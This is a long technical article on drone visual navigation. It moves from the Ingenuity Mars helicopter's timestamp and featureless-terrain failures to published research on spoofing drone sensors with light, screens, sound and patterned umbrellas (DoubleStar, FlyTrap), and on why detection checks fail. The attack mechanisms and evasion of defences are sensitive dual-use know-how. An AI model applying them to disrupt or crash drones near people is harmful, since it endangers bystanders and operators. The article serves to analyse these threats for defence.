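Ingenuity landed safely despite the timestamp errors partly because its software stopped using camera images in the last phase of every descent. According to NASA, the purpose was to keep the motion estimates smooth and continuous. A sudden correction causes a brief wobble at a height of 10 metres, but just above the ground it can tilt the aircraft as its legs touch. The view also gets worse near the surface, because the rotors stir up dust and the helicopter's shadow takes up more of the picture.

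During the blind phase, the helicopter relies on dead reckoning for a few seconds. After 5 seconds, a constant tilt error of half a degree produces a speed error of 0.16 m/s on Mars and 0.43 m/s on Earth, where gravity is stronger. Ingenuity's design allowed a sideways speed of about 0.5 m/s at touchdown, so this error would use up about a third of the allowance on Mars but most of it on Earth. A patrol drone using the same method would need either a shorter blind phase or a more accurate tilt estimate.

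On Flight 6, ignoring the camera during the final descent removed the source of the false corrections when they were most dangerous. The helicopter stopped oscillating, levelled out and touched down at the planned speed. The method depends on a reasonably accurate estimate of velocity when the helicopter stops using the camera, because dead reckoning carries any error in speed through to touchdown.

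The team left the colour camera off for the next two flights and then updated the software. *NASA's Ingenuity Mars helicopter flies again after unscheduled landing* (2023) reports that the update reduced the effect of lost images and worked for 46 flights. On Flight 53, in July 2023, more navigation images went missing than the update could tolerate. This time the helicopter cut its flight short using LAND_NOW, a program that landed it as soon as possible in any of a few dozen abnormal situations, according to Teddy Tzanetos, a former team lead quoted in Mars Daily's *Ingenuity flies again after unscheduled landing*. It landed after 74 seconds, having flown 142 metres at a height of 5 metres.

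The two flights show two reasonable responses to the same kind of fault. Continuing to fly relies on the stability margin, but the fault may get worse. Landing immediately avoids that risk if the ground below is safe to land on.

### Warnings from the sand

Engineers knew before Ingenuity flew that bare sand was a problem for visual navigation. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) noted that visual odometry sometimes fails completely where the ground near a rover has almost no usable texture, as in parts of Meridiani Planum, the plain that NASA's Opportunity rover explored. A rover can stop and turn its camera towards better ground, but a helicopter with a fixed downward camera has to use whatever lies beneath it.

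JPL had designed Ingenuity's system for pebbly, flat terrain. As with optical flow, a wrong distance to the ground gives a wrong speed. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), which develops navigation for a larger Mars helicopter, identifies the flat-ground assumption as a limit of Ingenuity's system. If the helicopter is 10 metres above the assumed plane, a feature on a 2-metre crest is only 8 metres away, so it crosses the picture 25 per cent faster than a feature on the plane would. On Flight 9, over the dunes of a region called Séítah, the team slowed the helicopter to limit such errors. It still landed 47 metres from the centre of its target area, just inside the edge.

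In December 2021, Flight 18 ended on a sandy site that the team had chosen because it had no rocks to damage the helicopter. NASA explained before the next flight that the software had reported too few features to track during the landing. The team planned to loosen the fault-protection settings so that a shortage of features would be less likely to cut Flight 19 short. This was reasonable for a helicopter that had to take off from the same sand, but a looser limit also lets an aircraft fly longer on poor data.

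Two years later, Ingenuity reached a field of steep sand ripples. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes the widest stretch of relatively featureless ground the helicopter had crossed. Chief engineer Travis Brown said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the navigation system was beginning to struggle on that flight, but was still within the range of past experience. On Flight 71, trouble with visual navigation triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times what its design allowed, then bounced and ploughed through the sand, but appeared undamaged.

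The team now needed to locate the helicopter. They planned Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the surroundings. The flight began in the same field of ripples.

### Flight 72: too little to track

JPL and AeroVironment, a drone manufacturer that helped design Ingenuity, investigated the accident together. In JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Grip said that several scenarios fit the data but that the team considered one the most likely. The table separates the recorded facts from the reconstruction.

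| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and began its descent at 19 s | Flight data |
| From about 20 s, the software could not find enough features to track | Flight data |
| By 32 s the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact | Flight data |
| It touched down with a high sideways speed | Inferred from photographs of marks in the sand |
| All four blades broke about a third of the way from the tip | Later photographs |
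| Bending loads broke them after touchdown | Inferred from the similar breaks and a structural analysis |
| The damaged rotor then drew so much power that the radio failed | Part of the most likely scenario |

The often-repeated speed of 2.5 m/s is from Flight 71. For Flight 72, Grip relied on similar traces, which showed that the helicopter had again bounced and thrown sand away from its landing gear. These traces are good evidence of a hard sideways landing but don't give a precise speed.

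Scientific American reported in January 2024 that the damage suggested a rotor had hit the surface. The team at first accepted this simpler explanation but later dropped it because all four blades had broken at a similar weak point, which suggests they had carried similar loads. In CBS News' *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter*, Grip described what probably happened instead. Ingenuity came down moving sideways onto what was probably the steepest slope of any of its landings. On contact, the body whipped round to line up with the slope. The stiff rotor had to follow almost instantly while its blades were moving at nearly 400 miles per hour, and the bending forces snapped them. The unbalanced rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root.

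The order of events around landing remains uncertain. According to SpaceNews, Grip said that fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 might have caused the blades to break just before touchdown. Even if that happened, the flight data show that the camera images had too few features at around the start of the descent.

A shortage of features can lead the filter to make wrong corrections, which is worse than making none. Grip explained in The Space Review that any system of this type picks up both good and bad features, looks for a consensus among them and discards those that disagree. If 90 features out of 100 move together, the software can safely discard the other 10. If only 8 remain and 4 of them are false, there is no clear majority, and the software may keep the wrong ones. A gradual loss of features can therefore mislead a drone.

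Another article in The Space Review suggested that Ingenuity may have started to follow its own shadow as it came down. This is unproven, but the geometry makes it plausible. The shadow always lies directly opposite the Sun, so it stays at almost the same place in the picture however fast the helicopter moves sideways. In level flight, software that tracks only the edge of the shadow would estimate a ground speed of about zero, so the outer loop would not brake.

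By a rough calculation, drift alone could have pushed the helicopter past its design limit for sideways speed, 0.5 m/s, even without false features. About 12 seconds passed between the loss of features and the end of contact. Over that time on Mars, a constant tilt error of about 0.65 degrees would produce a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s. Reaching 2.5 m/s, the speed of the previous landing, would require an error of more than 3 degrees. If Flight 72 came down that fast, false features probably contributed, or the velocity estimate was already poor when the descent began.

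This is also why ignoring the camera near the ground could not save Flight 72 as it had saved Flight 6. On Flight 6, the camera supplied false corrections, and without them the IMU was accurate enough for a few seconds. By the end of Flight 72, the velocity estimate had probably been wrong for some time, and the remaining sensors could not measure the error.

### From Mars to a patrol route

The timestamp fault could happen on any drone that combines a camera with an IMU, over any kind of terrain. Satellite positioning would keep the position error from accumulating, but it would not remove the mismatch between camera and gyroscopes during a turn. A manufacturer can test for the fault on the ground by rotating the drone by hand and checking that the gyroscopes and the pictures show the rotation starting at the same moment. If the camera numbers its frames, the software can detect a missing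 one before it assigns the next timestamp.

Featureless ground is also a problem on Earth. NASA's *Drone Test Flight Over Sand Dunes* describes how JPL researchers flew a drone over the dunes of Death Valley in September 2025 to develop software for bland terrain. Fresh snow and uniform tarmac pose much the same problem as sand. Navigation software finds few features, and some of them, such as blowing snow or the drone's own shadow, may not be part of the ground. At night, a drone's lamps can create another false reference because the edge of the lit patch moves with the drone.

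Unlike featureless ground, water can have plenty of visible features, but they can all be moving. If wind pushes ripples across a reservoir at 0.5 m/s, a drone that holds its position over them will drift at the same speed. Counting features would have exposed the problem on Flight 72, but it wouldn't reveal this error, and neither would comparing the features' motions, because they match. As with the drifting mist, the software needs an independent measurement.

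In the open, a patrol drone gets that measurement from its satellite receiver, so its situation closely resembles Flight 72 only where reception is also poor, such as over a wet loading yard between tall buildings. An operator can identify many of these places in advance, although the first snowfall of winter may add several more overnight.

The way Ingenuity broke depended much more on conditions on Mars. It needed a stiff rotor 1.2 metres across, turning at more than 2,400 revolutions per minute, to fly in an atmosphere about a hundredth as dense as Earth's. A patrol drone that lands while moving sideways is more likely to tip over and strike the ground with its propellers. Because Earth's gravity is stronger, the same tilt error builds up sideways speed 2.6 times as fast there as on Mars. Landing immediately was also a much easier choice for Ingenuity because there was nobody below.

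Drone operators on Earth face a choice much like the team's choice of landing site before Flight 19. A smooth, empty surface is attractive for emergency landings because it has no obstacles, but it also lacks features for the camera to track. An operator who chooses plain tarmac can paint a large irregular pattern on it, which gives the camera fixed features without adding an obstacle. The pattern has to be visible at night and cleared after snow.

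## Experiments with false motion and false obstacles

Ripples on a reservoir or a helicopter's shadow can mislead a camera by accident. Security researchers have produced similar errors on purpose by changing the light that reaches the camera, without altering the drone's software. False motion corrupts the drone's estimate of its speed, and the outer loop then corrects for drift that isn't happening. A false obstacle doesn't affect that estimate but appears to block the path, so the drone stops or turns aside. The best-known experiments date from 2015 to 2021. Drones have changed since then, but many still calculate speed and distance the same way.

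### False motion

Optical flow gives speed over the ground as the height h times the picture's angular rate ωi, less the drone's own measured rotation ωr:

v = h·(ωi − ωr)

A single downward camera cannot determine a drone's height, as Braber (2017) noted in a thesis on stabilising small drones. A slow movement near the ground and a fast one high above it can shift the picture by the same amount, so the height has to come from another sensor.

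The formula also assumes that the ground is still. According to *Drones security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Padua, when the picture of the ground shifts, the software therefore attributes the shift to the drone's movement.

Suppose a drone is hovering at 10 metres when a patch of light slides across the ground below, making the picture move at 0.1 radians per second. The speed estimate becomes 10 × 0.1 = 1 m/s, although the drone is still. The outer loop corrects for this false drift by moving the drone in the opposite direction to the drift, until it keeps pace with the light at 1 m/s. After half a minute, the drone is about 30 metres from where it should be.

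The formula multiplies the false flow by the drone's height, but a light moving over the ground at 1 m/s appears to move more slowly from higher up. The two effects cancel out, so flying higher does not increase the error. Height does change how much of the picture the light fills. From 3 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip of ground about 3.5 metres wide, so a patch of light that wide spans the picture. From 30 metres, the height of the patrol drone in the earlier example, the same patch takes up about one per cent of the picture.

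Optical flow can also fail without any false motion. According to MathWorks' *Optical Flow with Parrot Minidrones*, the camera may not detect movement over a uniform surface or in low light, which makes the flow values zero. In the formula, zero flow means zero speed, so the wind can carry the drone away without any correction. MathWorks warns that the drone may drift and crash, and added logic for predicting a crash to its example project. If the software marked these zero readings as invalid, the drone would be blinded rather than misled by a false speed.

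*Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider could influence a drone's movement with false optical flow. The team studied the Lucas–Kanade method, a standard way to calculate optical flow. It takes a small patch of the picture, assumes that all the points in it move together and keep their brightness, and finds the shift that best explains the change between two frames. This calculation can't distinguish moving ground from moving light. The team simulated how far an attacker could mislead the method, then demonstrated the effect on two consumer drones, Parrot's AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter with an APM 2.5 flight controller.

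They also proposed a defence based on RANSAC ("random sample consensus"). Like Ingenuity's software, it looks for the motion that fits most features. It repeatedly picks a few features at random and tests the motion they imply.

Suppose the camera tracks 100 features from a height of 10 metres, 70 of them on still ground and 30 on a moving patch of light with a flow of 0.1 radians per second. A simple average gives 0.03 radians per second, which at that height is a false speed of 0.3 m/s. RANSAC finds the 70 features with zero motion and ignores the other 30. If 60 of the 100 features are on the light, RANSAC selects the false motion and discards the 40 correct features as errors. Davidson and colleagues considered a weighted version of RANSAC more robust.

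RANSAC counts features, so the light's effect depends on more than how much of the picture it covers. Smooth tarmac at night, like bare sand on Mars, has few real features, so a small patch of light may supply most of the features that the camera can track.

In the open, satellite readings of velocity can expose the false motion, but Sharifi and colleagues point out that civilian satellite signals are unencrypted, so an attacker can manipulate them too.

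### A false position indoors

Indoors, a drone usually has no satellite signal to compare with its camera. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, using an indoor security patrol as their example. They targeted ORB-SLAM3, widely used open-source software that builds a map from camera images while locating the camera within it.

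The researchers kept a camera still for 30 seconds, about a metre from a screen showing moving images. In every run in which the software started properly, the camera's estimated position moved by 124 to 252 metres. The results were similar at noon and at night.

An error of 252 metres in 30 seconds means an average speed of 8.4 m/s. This should be easy to detect, because accelerometers would have registered the acceleration if the drone had really reached that speed. A speed limit, like the 0.8 m/s check in the nano-drone experiment, would also have rejected the result. A slower false movement could pass both checks, as the drifting mist did.

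To test how such an error would affect a flight, the team simulated a drone flying towards a screen in a warehouse, 3 metres above the floor. The moving images on the screen made the drone's estimated position rise, so the steering software sent the drone down. With the largest of three screens, the drone ended up about 70 metres below its starting point. It had started on the floor, so the simulator apparently let it pass through. A real drone would have crashed after descending 3 metres, so the 70 metres only indicate how long the error kept growing.

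The size of the error depended on how much of the picture the false images filled. In a simulated version of the test with the stationary camera, the error usually shrank when the screen filled less than about half of the view. In some of these runs the software lost track of the camera's position altogether, which a drone can at least detect.

Ebine and colleagues used a simplified model of flight, not a commercial drone, and a steering method that they described as not widely adopted. They noted that commercial drones may have extra filtering. Their method required the drone to come within about a metre of the images. They rated the risk outdoors as low, because ORB-SLAM3 is much less accurate there and outdoor drones are unlikely to depend on it.

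One suggested defence is to combine the camera with an IMU or lidar. Lidar adds weight and shortens the flight, but almost every drone already carries an IMU, so using it adds no weight. The other is to remove moving objects from the images before calculating the drone's position. This works well for a person walking past, but if the false images fill the view, the software first has to determine whether the wall or the drone is moving.

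### False obstacles

A false obstacle comes from an error in the disparity d, the shift of an object between the two images of a stereo pair. For cameras 0.1 metres apart with a focal length of 700 pixels, the stereo formula Z = f·B/d becomes

Z = 70/d

in metres. A wall 20 metres away has a disparity of 3.5 pixels. If the software pairs the wrong points and gets 35 pixels, it places an obstacle at 2 metres. The patrol drone in the earlier example needs about 4 metres to stop, so an obstacle that close calls for the strongest reaction the software has.

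The software matches patches that look alike, so it can wrongly pair two different bright spots. A strong light may cause more glare in one lens than in the other, or reflect between the glass surfaces inside a lens and leave a ghost spot elsewhere in the image. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022) used both effects to create false obstacles.

The team tested a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a popular camera drone, and two stereo cameras made for robots, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415. They also added bright patches to pairs of images and ran five matching programs on them, two classical and three based on neural networks. All five produced false distances. The researchers then gave the three networks real images from their experiments. One network removed one of the false obstacles, probably by smoothing it away, but the other false obstacles remained,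 so using a neural network is not a general defence.

Zhou and colleagues created false distances on the Phantom from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. With their lights at the default brightness, they put the range at 13 metres at night and 7 metres by day. A false distance does not always affect the flight, because the drone reacts only to obstacles closer than 6 metres. From 15 metres at default brightness, its only false reading was 16 metres. Across all the tests, the false readings ranged from 0.5 to 16 metres. The researchers tried each arrangement only three times, so the limits are approximate.

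The drone's response to a false obstacle depended on its flight mode. In the mode that assists a human pilot, it only braked. In a mode that follows a moving subject, it could steer around obstacles, so a false one could change its course. A drone in this mode also relies on the subject's apparent size, which can mislead it separately. The team used ArduPilot with a Microsoft flight simulator to test some further cases.

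| False reading | Response | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead, pilot flying | Braked and hovered, although the pilot commanded it forward | Real drone |
| Obstacle near the path, drone following a subject | Drifted away from its path | Real drone |
| Obstacle changing sides, drone following a subject | Shook from side to side | Real drone |
| Obstacle ahead and to the right | Drifted left | Simulation |
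| Obstacle within the avoidance distance | Moved backwards | Simulation |
| Distant reading in place of a real obstacle | Flew on towards the obstacle | Simulation |

Braking is the mildest of these responses. A patrol drone that hovers in front of a false obstacle drains its battery and leaves the rest of the site unwatched, but it stays on a route the operator has checked. If it turns aside, it leaves that route. In the most dangerous case, the last in the table, the drone ignores a real obstacle. The researchers demonstrated this only in simulation.

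In the first case, the avoidance system overrode the pilot, as its designers intended, so that a pilot who had not noticed a tree could not fly into it. The same override also prevents a pilot who can see that the air is clear from flying the drone through a false obstacle.

Zhou and colleagues also suggested that their method could drive a spying drone away from private property. This would be risky because the person on the ground has only coarse control over where the drone goes, and it may drift over other people.

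### Light, height and speed

The daytime tests took place in 4,000 lux, which is dim compared with direct sun, which can exceed 100,000 lux. The researchers reported that stronger daylight could defeat their method, because the camera's automatic exposure keeps the background clear and the added light stands out less. Their daytime figure of 7 or 8 metres therefore applies to gloomy weather. The less favourable figure applies to a night patrol, since a bright source stands out more when there is little other light.

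In the bad-weather tests, the drone flew at 1 m/s and a height of 2 to 3 metres. Rain, snow and a 20-mile-per-hour wind did not prevent the effect, but the team warned that greater speed or height could. The patrol drone in the earlier example flies five times as fast and at least ten times as high. At 30 metres, it is twice as far from anyone on the ground as the greatest distance tested. It comes within that distance when it takes off, lands or descends to inspect something, so an operator can reduce the risk by keeping takeoff, landing and inspection sites inside the fence.

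The method also affected only one stereo camera at a time. A drone with cameras on several sides would still detect real obstacles in the other directions, so it could avoid them if it turned aside.

### Why a second sensor may not help

Adding another kind of sensor is an obvious defence, and Zhou and colleagues tested one version of it. The RealSense camera can project an infrared pattern onto its surroundings, calculate depth from how the pattern bends, and combine the result with depth from its stereo pair. The false obstacle appeared in every test, whether the infrared system was off or on, both indoors and outdoors and at various distances.

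The team thinks the strong light probably washed out the infrared pattern. If so, one light source disabled both ways of measuring depth, which is a common-cause failure. Radar and ultrasound do not depend on light, and lidar might also resist the effect, but the team left those combinations for later work.

Designers who add an independent sensor must still choose what the drone should do when that sensor and the camera disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5 per cent of real obstacles, independently of each other. If the drone brakes only when both detect something, it misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent of obstacles. If it brakes when either one does, it misses only 0.05² = 0.25 per cent, but a single misled sensor can then stop it. Zhou and colleagues expected that a vehicle designed to put safety first might treat a false obstacle as real even when some of its sensors disagreed.

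For a drone that can hover, braking on either signal is usually the better choice, because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than a collision. Swerving on one signal is harder to justify. The drone could brake first, then turn aside only if the second sensor confirms the obstacle.

The researchers considered several cheaper defences. Software could look for saturated pixels, those too bright for the camera to measure, and reject any distance based on them. The drone would then have no distance reading instead of a false one, though a low sun or a floodlight could trigger the same check. A lens hood blocks some stray light, but it narrows the camera's field of view and does not block a source directly in front. Polarising film reduced glare from the sun but did not stop the light used in these experiments.

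### Sound and the gyroscope

When a drone stops using a misleading camera, it relies more on its inertial sensors, as Ingenuity did in the last phase of each descent. But *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) showed that sound could disturb some of the gyroscopes that small drones use as inertial sensors.

These gyroscopes contain a tiny vibrating mass. When the drone rotates, the mass bends sideways, and the sensor calculates the rate of rotation from the amount of bending. Sound at the mass's natural frequency can also shake it, so the sensor registers rotation that isn't happening. Son and colleagues tested 15 gyroscope models with sound, which disturbed the readings of seven. In the worst case, the readings scattered about 31 times as widely as normal. The other eight may not be immune, because the tests failed to find the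 natural frequencies that manufacturers list for five of them.

The team then built two drones, each with one of the seven gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software used the gyroscope readings without checking them, and the motor commands swung between their minimum and maximum values. In a recorded run, the drone climbed normally again once the sound stopped.

The other drone was unaffected. Sound disturbed only its gyroscope's measurement of rotation about the vertical axis, which determines heading, and the drone also had a compass to measure heading. The compass relies on a different physical effect from the gyroscope, so it could protect the drone as the infrared system had failed to do for the RealSense camera.

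The sound source in these flights was on the drone, a few centimetres from the gyroscope. Son and colleagues calculated that a powerful source could work from farther away, but they did not test this in flight. They also chose gyroscopes they knew were sensitive to sound, so the crashes do not show how many drones were vulnerable in 2015, let alone today.

A gyroscope error also affects the speed estimated from optical flow, because the software subtracts the measured rotation from the image's motion. At a height of 10 metres, a steady error of 0.1 radians per second produces a false speed of 1 m/s, the same as the moving light did.

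Making a drone crash is easier than making it fly to a chosen place. According to 2026 slides from POSTECH, a South Korean university, researchers had already studied false inertial readings, but nobody had yet examined using them for targeted steering. The slides trace the two paths that gyroscope readings take through PX4 and ArduPilot. A fast path goes straight to the rotation controller in the inner loop, and a slower one passes through the state estimator to the outer loop. A strong disturbance can therefore topple the drone before the outer loop sets a wrong course.

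### From a false reading to a changed course

Most of the experiments since then have examined one part of the control chain at a time. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against drones, ground robots and self-driving cars to determine which false readings would change a vehicle's movement. For each attack, two experts separately diagrammed the steps from the false reading to the physical result, with the conditions for each step, then settled their differences.

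Zhang and colleagues mainly argue that misleading a component does not necessarily endanger the vehicle. To do so, a false reading has to survive comparison with other sensors, last long enough and appear in a place that matters to the planned path. For optical flow, they found that projected light could cause drift, especially at low altitudes or indoors, which is consistent with a patch of light filling more of the camera's view at close range. They judged that the strong-light method of Zhou and colleagues produced large errors that could lead to braking or drifting, but rated its precision as medium and its continuity as medium too, since it affects many frames but not reliably every one.

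A drone need not react to an obstacle that appears in a single frame, so it matters how consistently a false obstacle appears. For example, a drone's software might brake only if an obstacle appears in at least three of the last five frames. A false obstacle with an 80 per cent chance of appearing in each frame, independently of the others, would pass this test 94 per cent of the time. One with a 30 per cent chance would pass only 16 per cent of the time. The test removes brief flashes and most random mismatches, but it does little to stop persistent false obstacles and slightly delays the drone's reaction to real ones.

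It is hard to say whether newer drones are safer, because the experiments used different aircraft, distances and definitions of success. Zhou and colleagues counted a false obstacle on the Phantom only if it was near enough to trigger avoidance, while Ebine and colleagues measured how far the estimated position of a stationary camera moved. Sharifi and colleagues report the same difficulty in research on radio jamming, which has no standard benchmark. An operator who wants to know how a particular patrol drone responds to glare or moving light therefore has to ask its manufacturer for flight tests of that model, at the heights and light levels of the route.

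## FlyTrap: a tracking drone drawn towards its target

A drone that follows a person must estimate its distance from that person as well as its own position. In February 2026, researchers from the University of California, Irvine presented FlyTrap at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In their experiments, a patterned umbrella made tracking drones move towards the person holding it. The pattern distorted only the drone's estimate of the person's size in the picture, so the inner loop and the state estimator could work normally.

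### Control by box size

To start tracking, an operator selects a person on the screen, and the software stores that part of the picture as a template. A neural network called a tracker then searches each new frame for the region that best matches the template, and returns a box around it with a confidence score. The drone turns, shifts sideways or changes height to keep the box centred, and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. Xie and colleagues describe using the box's size in this way as the most widely adopted method for real tracking drones to keep their distance. It is cheap because it needs only one camera and no distance sensor.

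The method works because things look smaller from farther away. For a person of height s at distance d, the height of the box in pixels is

p = f·s/d

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 10 metres fills a box 170 pixels high. If the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone flies forwards until it measures 170 pixels again.

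Now suppose that the person stands still but the tracker locks on to a region half as tall, 0.85 metres. The box is 85 pixels high, which is how tall the whole person would look from 20 metres. The drone flies forwards, and the box reaches 170 pixels when

d = 1,000 × 0.85/170 = 5 m

If the tracked region is a fraction r of the expected height, a drone that started at distance d₀ settles at r·d₀, so the error grows with the starting distance. At half the expected height, a drone following from 10 metres ends up 5 metres too close, while one following from 100 metres with a zoom lens would end up 50 metres too close.

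Halving the area of the box has a smaller effect, because its height falls only to about 0.71 of the original and the drone settles at 7.1 metres. Xie and colleagues define their "shrink rate" as a ratio of areas but use it as a ratio of lengths when they prove how far the drone will move.

The drone's approach depends on what happens to the box on the way. Suppose the software sets the forward speed, in metres per second, to half the apparent excess distance in metres. At 10 metres, the half-size region appears to be a person 20 metres away, which is 10 metres too far, so the drone flies at 5 m/s. At 6 metres, the person appears to be 12 metres away, and the drone slows to 1 m/s. Three seconds after starting from 10 metres, it is within about 25 centimetres of 5 metres, where it settles.

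If the tracker instead picks out a smaller and smaller region as the drone approaches, the box may stay at 85 pixels. The person then appears to remain 20 metres away, however close the drone gets. The drone keeps flying at 5 m/s and covers the whole 10 metres in two seconds.

No innovation test would detect either error, because the drone predicts its own movement correctly. Someone watching from the side would also struggle to tell the false approach from a normal one, at least until the drone was too close.

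A box can also shrink by accident. If a person walks behind a waist-high wall and the tracker boxes only the visible half, the geometry is the same as in the first example. Software may guard against this by keeping the old box size for a while or stopping when the confidence score falls. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reports that in its test flights DJI's tracking software committed to a path after locking on to only part of the subject. This is one reviewer's impression, but it suggests that designers should worry about false box sizes even when nobody is trying to mislead the drone.

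### Trials with a drone carried by hand

In the trials that produced FlyTrap's highest success rates, an experimenter moved the drone forwards by hand on the ground, instead of flying it, until the box returned to its original size. This was safer and made distances easier to measure. Although a person took the place of the flight controls, the researchers call these trials "closed-loop" because each movement changed the next picture and therefore the next box.

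The team built the drone on a Holybro X500 frame with a PX4 autopilot, a small onboard computer and a RealSense camera that recorded at 640 by 480 pixels. They tested four trackers whose inner workings they fully knew. One was MixFormer, which uses the transformer design now common in artificial intelligence. The other three were versions of an older tracker, SiamRPN, built on the image networks AlexNet, ResNet and MobileNet. Each set of trials used seven starting distances from 6 to 12 metres.

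Xie and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the drone finished within a given distance of the umbrella. They used three distances: 9 metres, the reach of a net gun; 6 metres, a working range for misleading a stereo camera with light, as Zhou and colleagues had done in DoubleStar; and 0.5 metres, close enough for a person to push the umbrella into the drone. The team ran a second set of trials on MixFormer and the ResNet tracker with a "progressive" pattern, meant to make the tracked region keep shrinking as the drone came closer.

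| Tracker | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, progressive pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, progressive pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The first column is a weaker test than the 6-metre column. If the seven starting points were a metre apart, four of them were already within 9 metres, so a drone that never moved would have scored 57 per cent. Only one was already at 6 metres, and a drone that starts at 12 metres has to halve its distance to succeed at the 6-metre threshold. The MobileNet tracker's 85.7 per cent is six successes out of seven.

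The last column distinguishes the two kinds of error. A region of fixed size leaves the drone at a fixed fraction of its starting distance, which would have to be one twelfth for the drone to get from 6 metres to 0.5 metres. None of the four trackers brought the drone that close with the ordinary patterns, but both trackers that the team tested with the progressive patterns did so every time.

These results are good evidence about where the box-size rule would send a drone, but much weaker evidence about whether a drone in flight would get there. A real drone tilts as it accelerates, which moves the camera, and it might lose the target on the way. Wind and the air from its rotors would also move the umbrella. On the other hand, a drone approaching at speed could overshoot the point where the box regains its size, while a person walking slowly with it would not. The team also ran the trials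 in the same place and with the same person as in the videos they had used for preparation, which favoured success.

### Flights with three commercial drones

The researchers flew three consumer drones: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. They had no access to the drones' software. In *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (Military.com, 2026), Xie said the team chose these models because they were advanced and had a large share of the market.

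Each drone made ten flights. An observer walked alongside and used markers on the ground to estimate the horizontal distance x to the person. The team took the height h from the flight log or the controller and calculated the drone's distance to the person as √(h² + x²).

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
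| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 80% |

The two smaller drones follow from about 2 metres by design, so they start inside the larger thresholds. The columns for the Mini 4 Pro overlap. Three of its ten flights ended within 6 metres, three more between 6 and 9 metres, and four farther away.

Xie and colleagues label the 0.5-metre column "crash", but their criterion was the final distance, so the table doesn't show how many drones flew into somebody. They report that some flights ended in high-speed collisions but don't say how many. In the HoverAir demonstration, the person struck the drone with the umbrella once it was within reach.

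Ten flights per drone are also too few to estimate success rates precisely. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 31 to 83 per cent, and eight out of ten with about 49 to 94 per cent. The difference between the Neo and the HoverAir may therefore be due to chance. The Mini 4 Pro had no successes in ten flights at 0.5 metres, but even that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per cent.

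Two checks support the researchers' explanation. They repeated the flights with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted in ten tests, so covering the person was not enough to cause the approach. They also recorded the screen of the Mini 4 Pro's controller, which showed DJI's own tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella. But only one of the team's umbrellas worked on these three drones, whereas in the hand-moved trials every tracker had a pattern made for it. The results don't show that the same umbrella would mislead other drones, or that it would still mislead these three after a software update.

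At one point in the screen recording, the Mini 4 Pro was 5.3 metres up, descending at 2.5 m/s and flying forwards at 5 m/s. At the combined speed of about 5.6 m/s, a drone covers the 3 metres between 12 and 9 metres in about half a second. At the same rate of descent, it would reach the ground from 5.3 metres in just over two seconds. A patrol pilot supervising several drones could hardly notice the approach and react in time.

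### Checks on whether the picture makes sense

One way to detect a false box is to check the tracker's output against other information. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks, all from earlier research on autonomous vehicles. They first used patterns designed without the checks in mind, then patterns adapted to avoid them.

PercepGuard takes the boxes from the last ten frames and estimates what kind of object has that shape and moves that way. If the estimate is anything other than a pedestrian, it raises an alarm. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the result of a separate object detector and checks that the person's posture changes naturally. The table gives the share of cases in which each check raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

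| Check | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Original pattern | Adapted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard failed more clearly. With MixFormer, it raised slightly fewer alarms for the adapted patterns than for normal tracking, 2.2 per cent against 2.6. Lowering the threshold to catch more of them would also produce more false alarms. The check struggled because a person walking away from a drone also produces a box that shrinks smoothly and keeps a human shape, and this happens on most tracking flights.

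VOGUES still raised an alarm in about half of the cases, but it also raised one for two-thirds of ordinary umbrellas. For three of the four trackers, the adapted pattern caused fewer alarms than an ordinary umbrella. A drone that stopped following whenever VOGUES raised an alarm would be close to useless in the rain, and an operator who learned to ignore the alarm in wet weather would lose its protection.

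The third check, VisionGuard, monitors the drone's own movement for changes that don't fit its recent behaviour. In a simulator running PX4, it missed the false approach at every threshold the researchers tried, including some at which normal tracking set it off. The evidence is thin, because the comparison used only one false approach and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long and in a straight line. Still, the result makes sense, because tracking drones also close gaps gently in normal flight.

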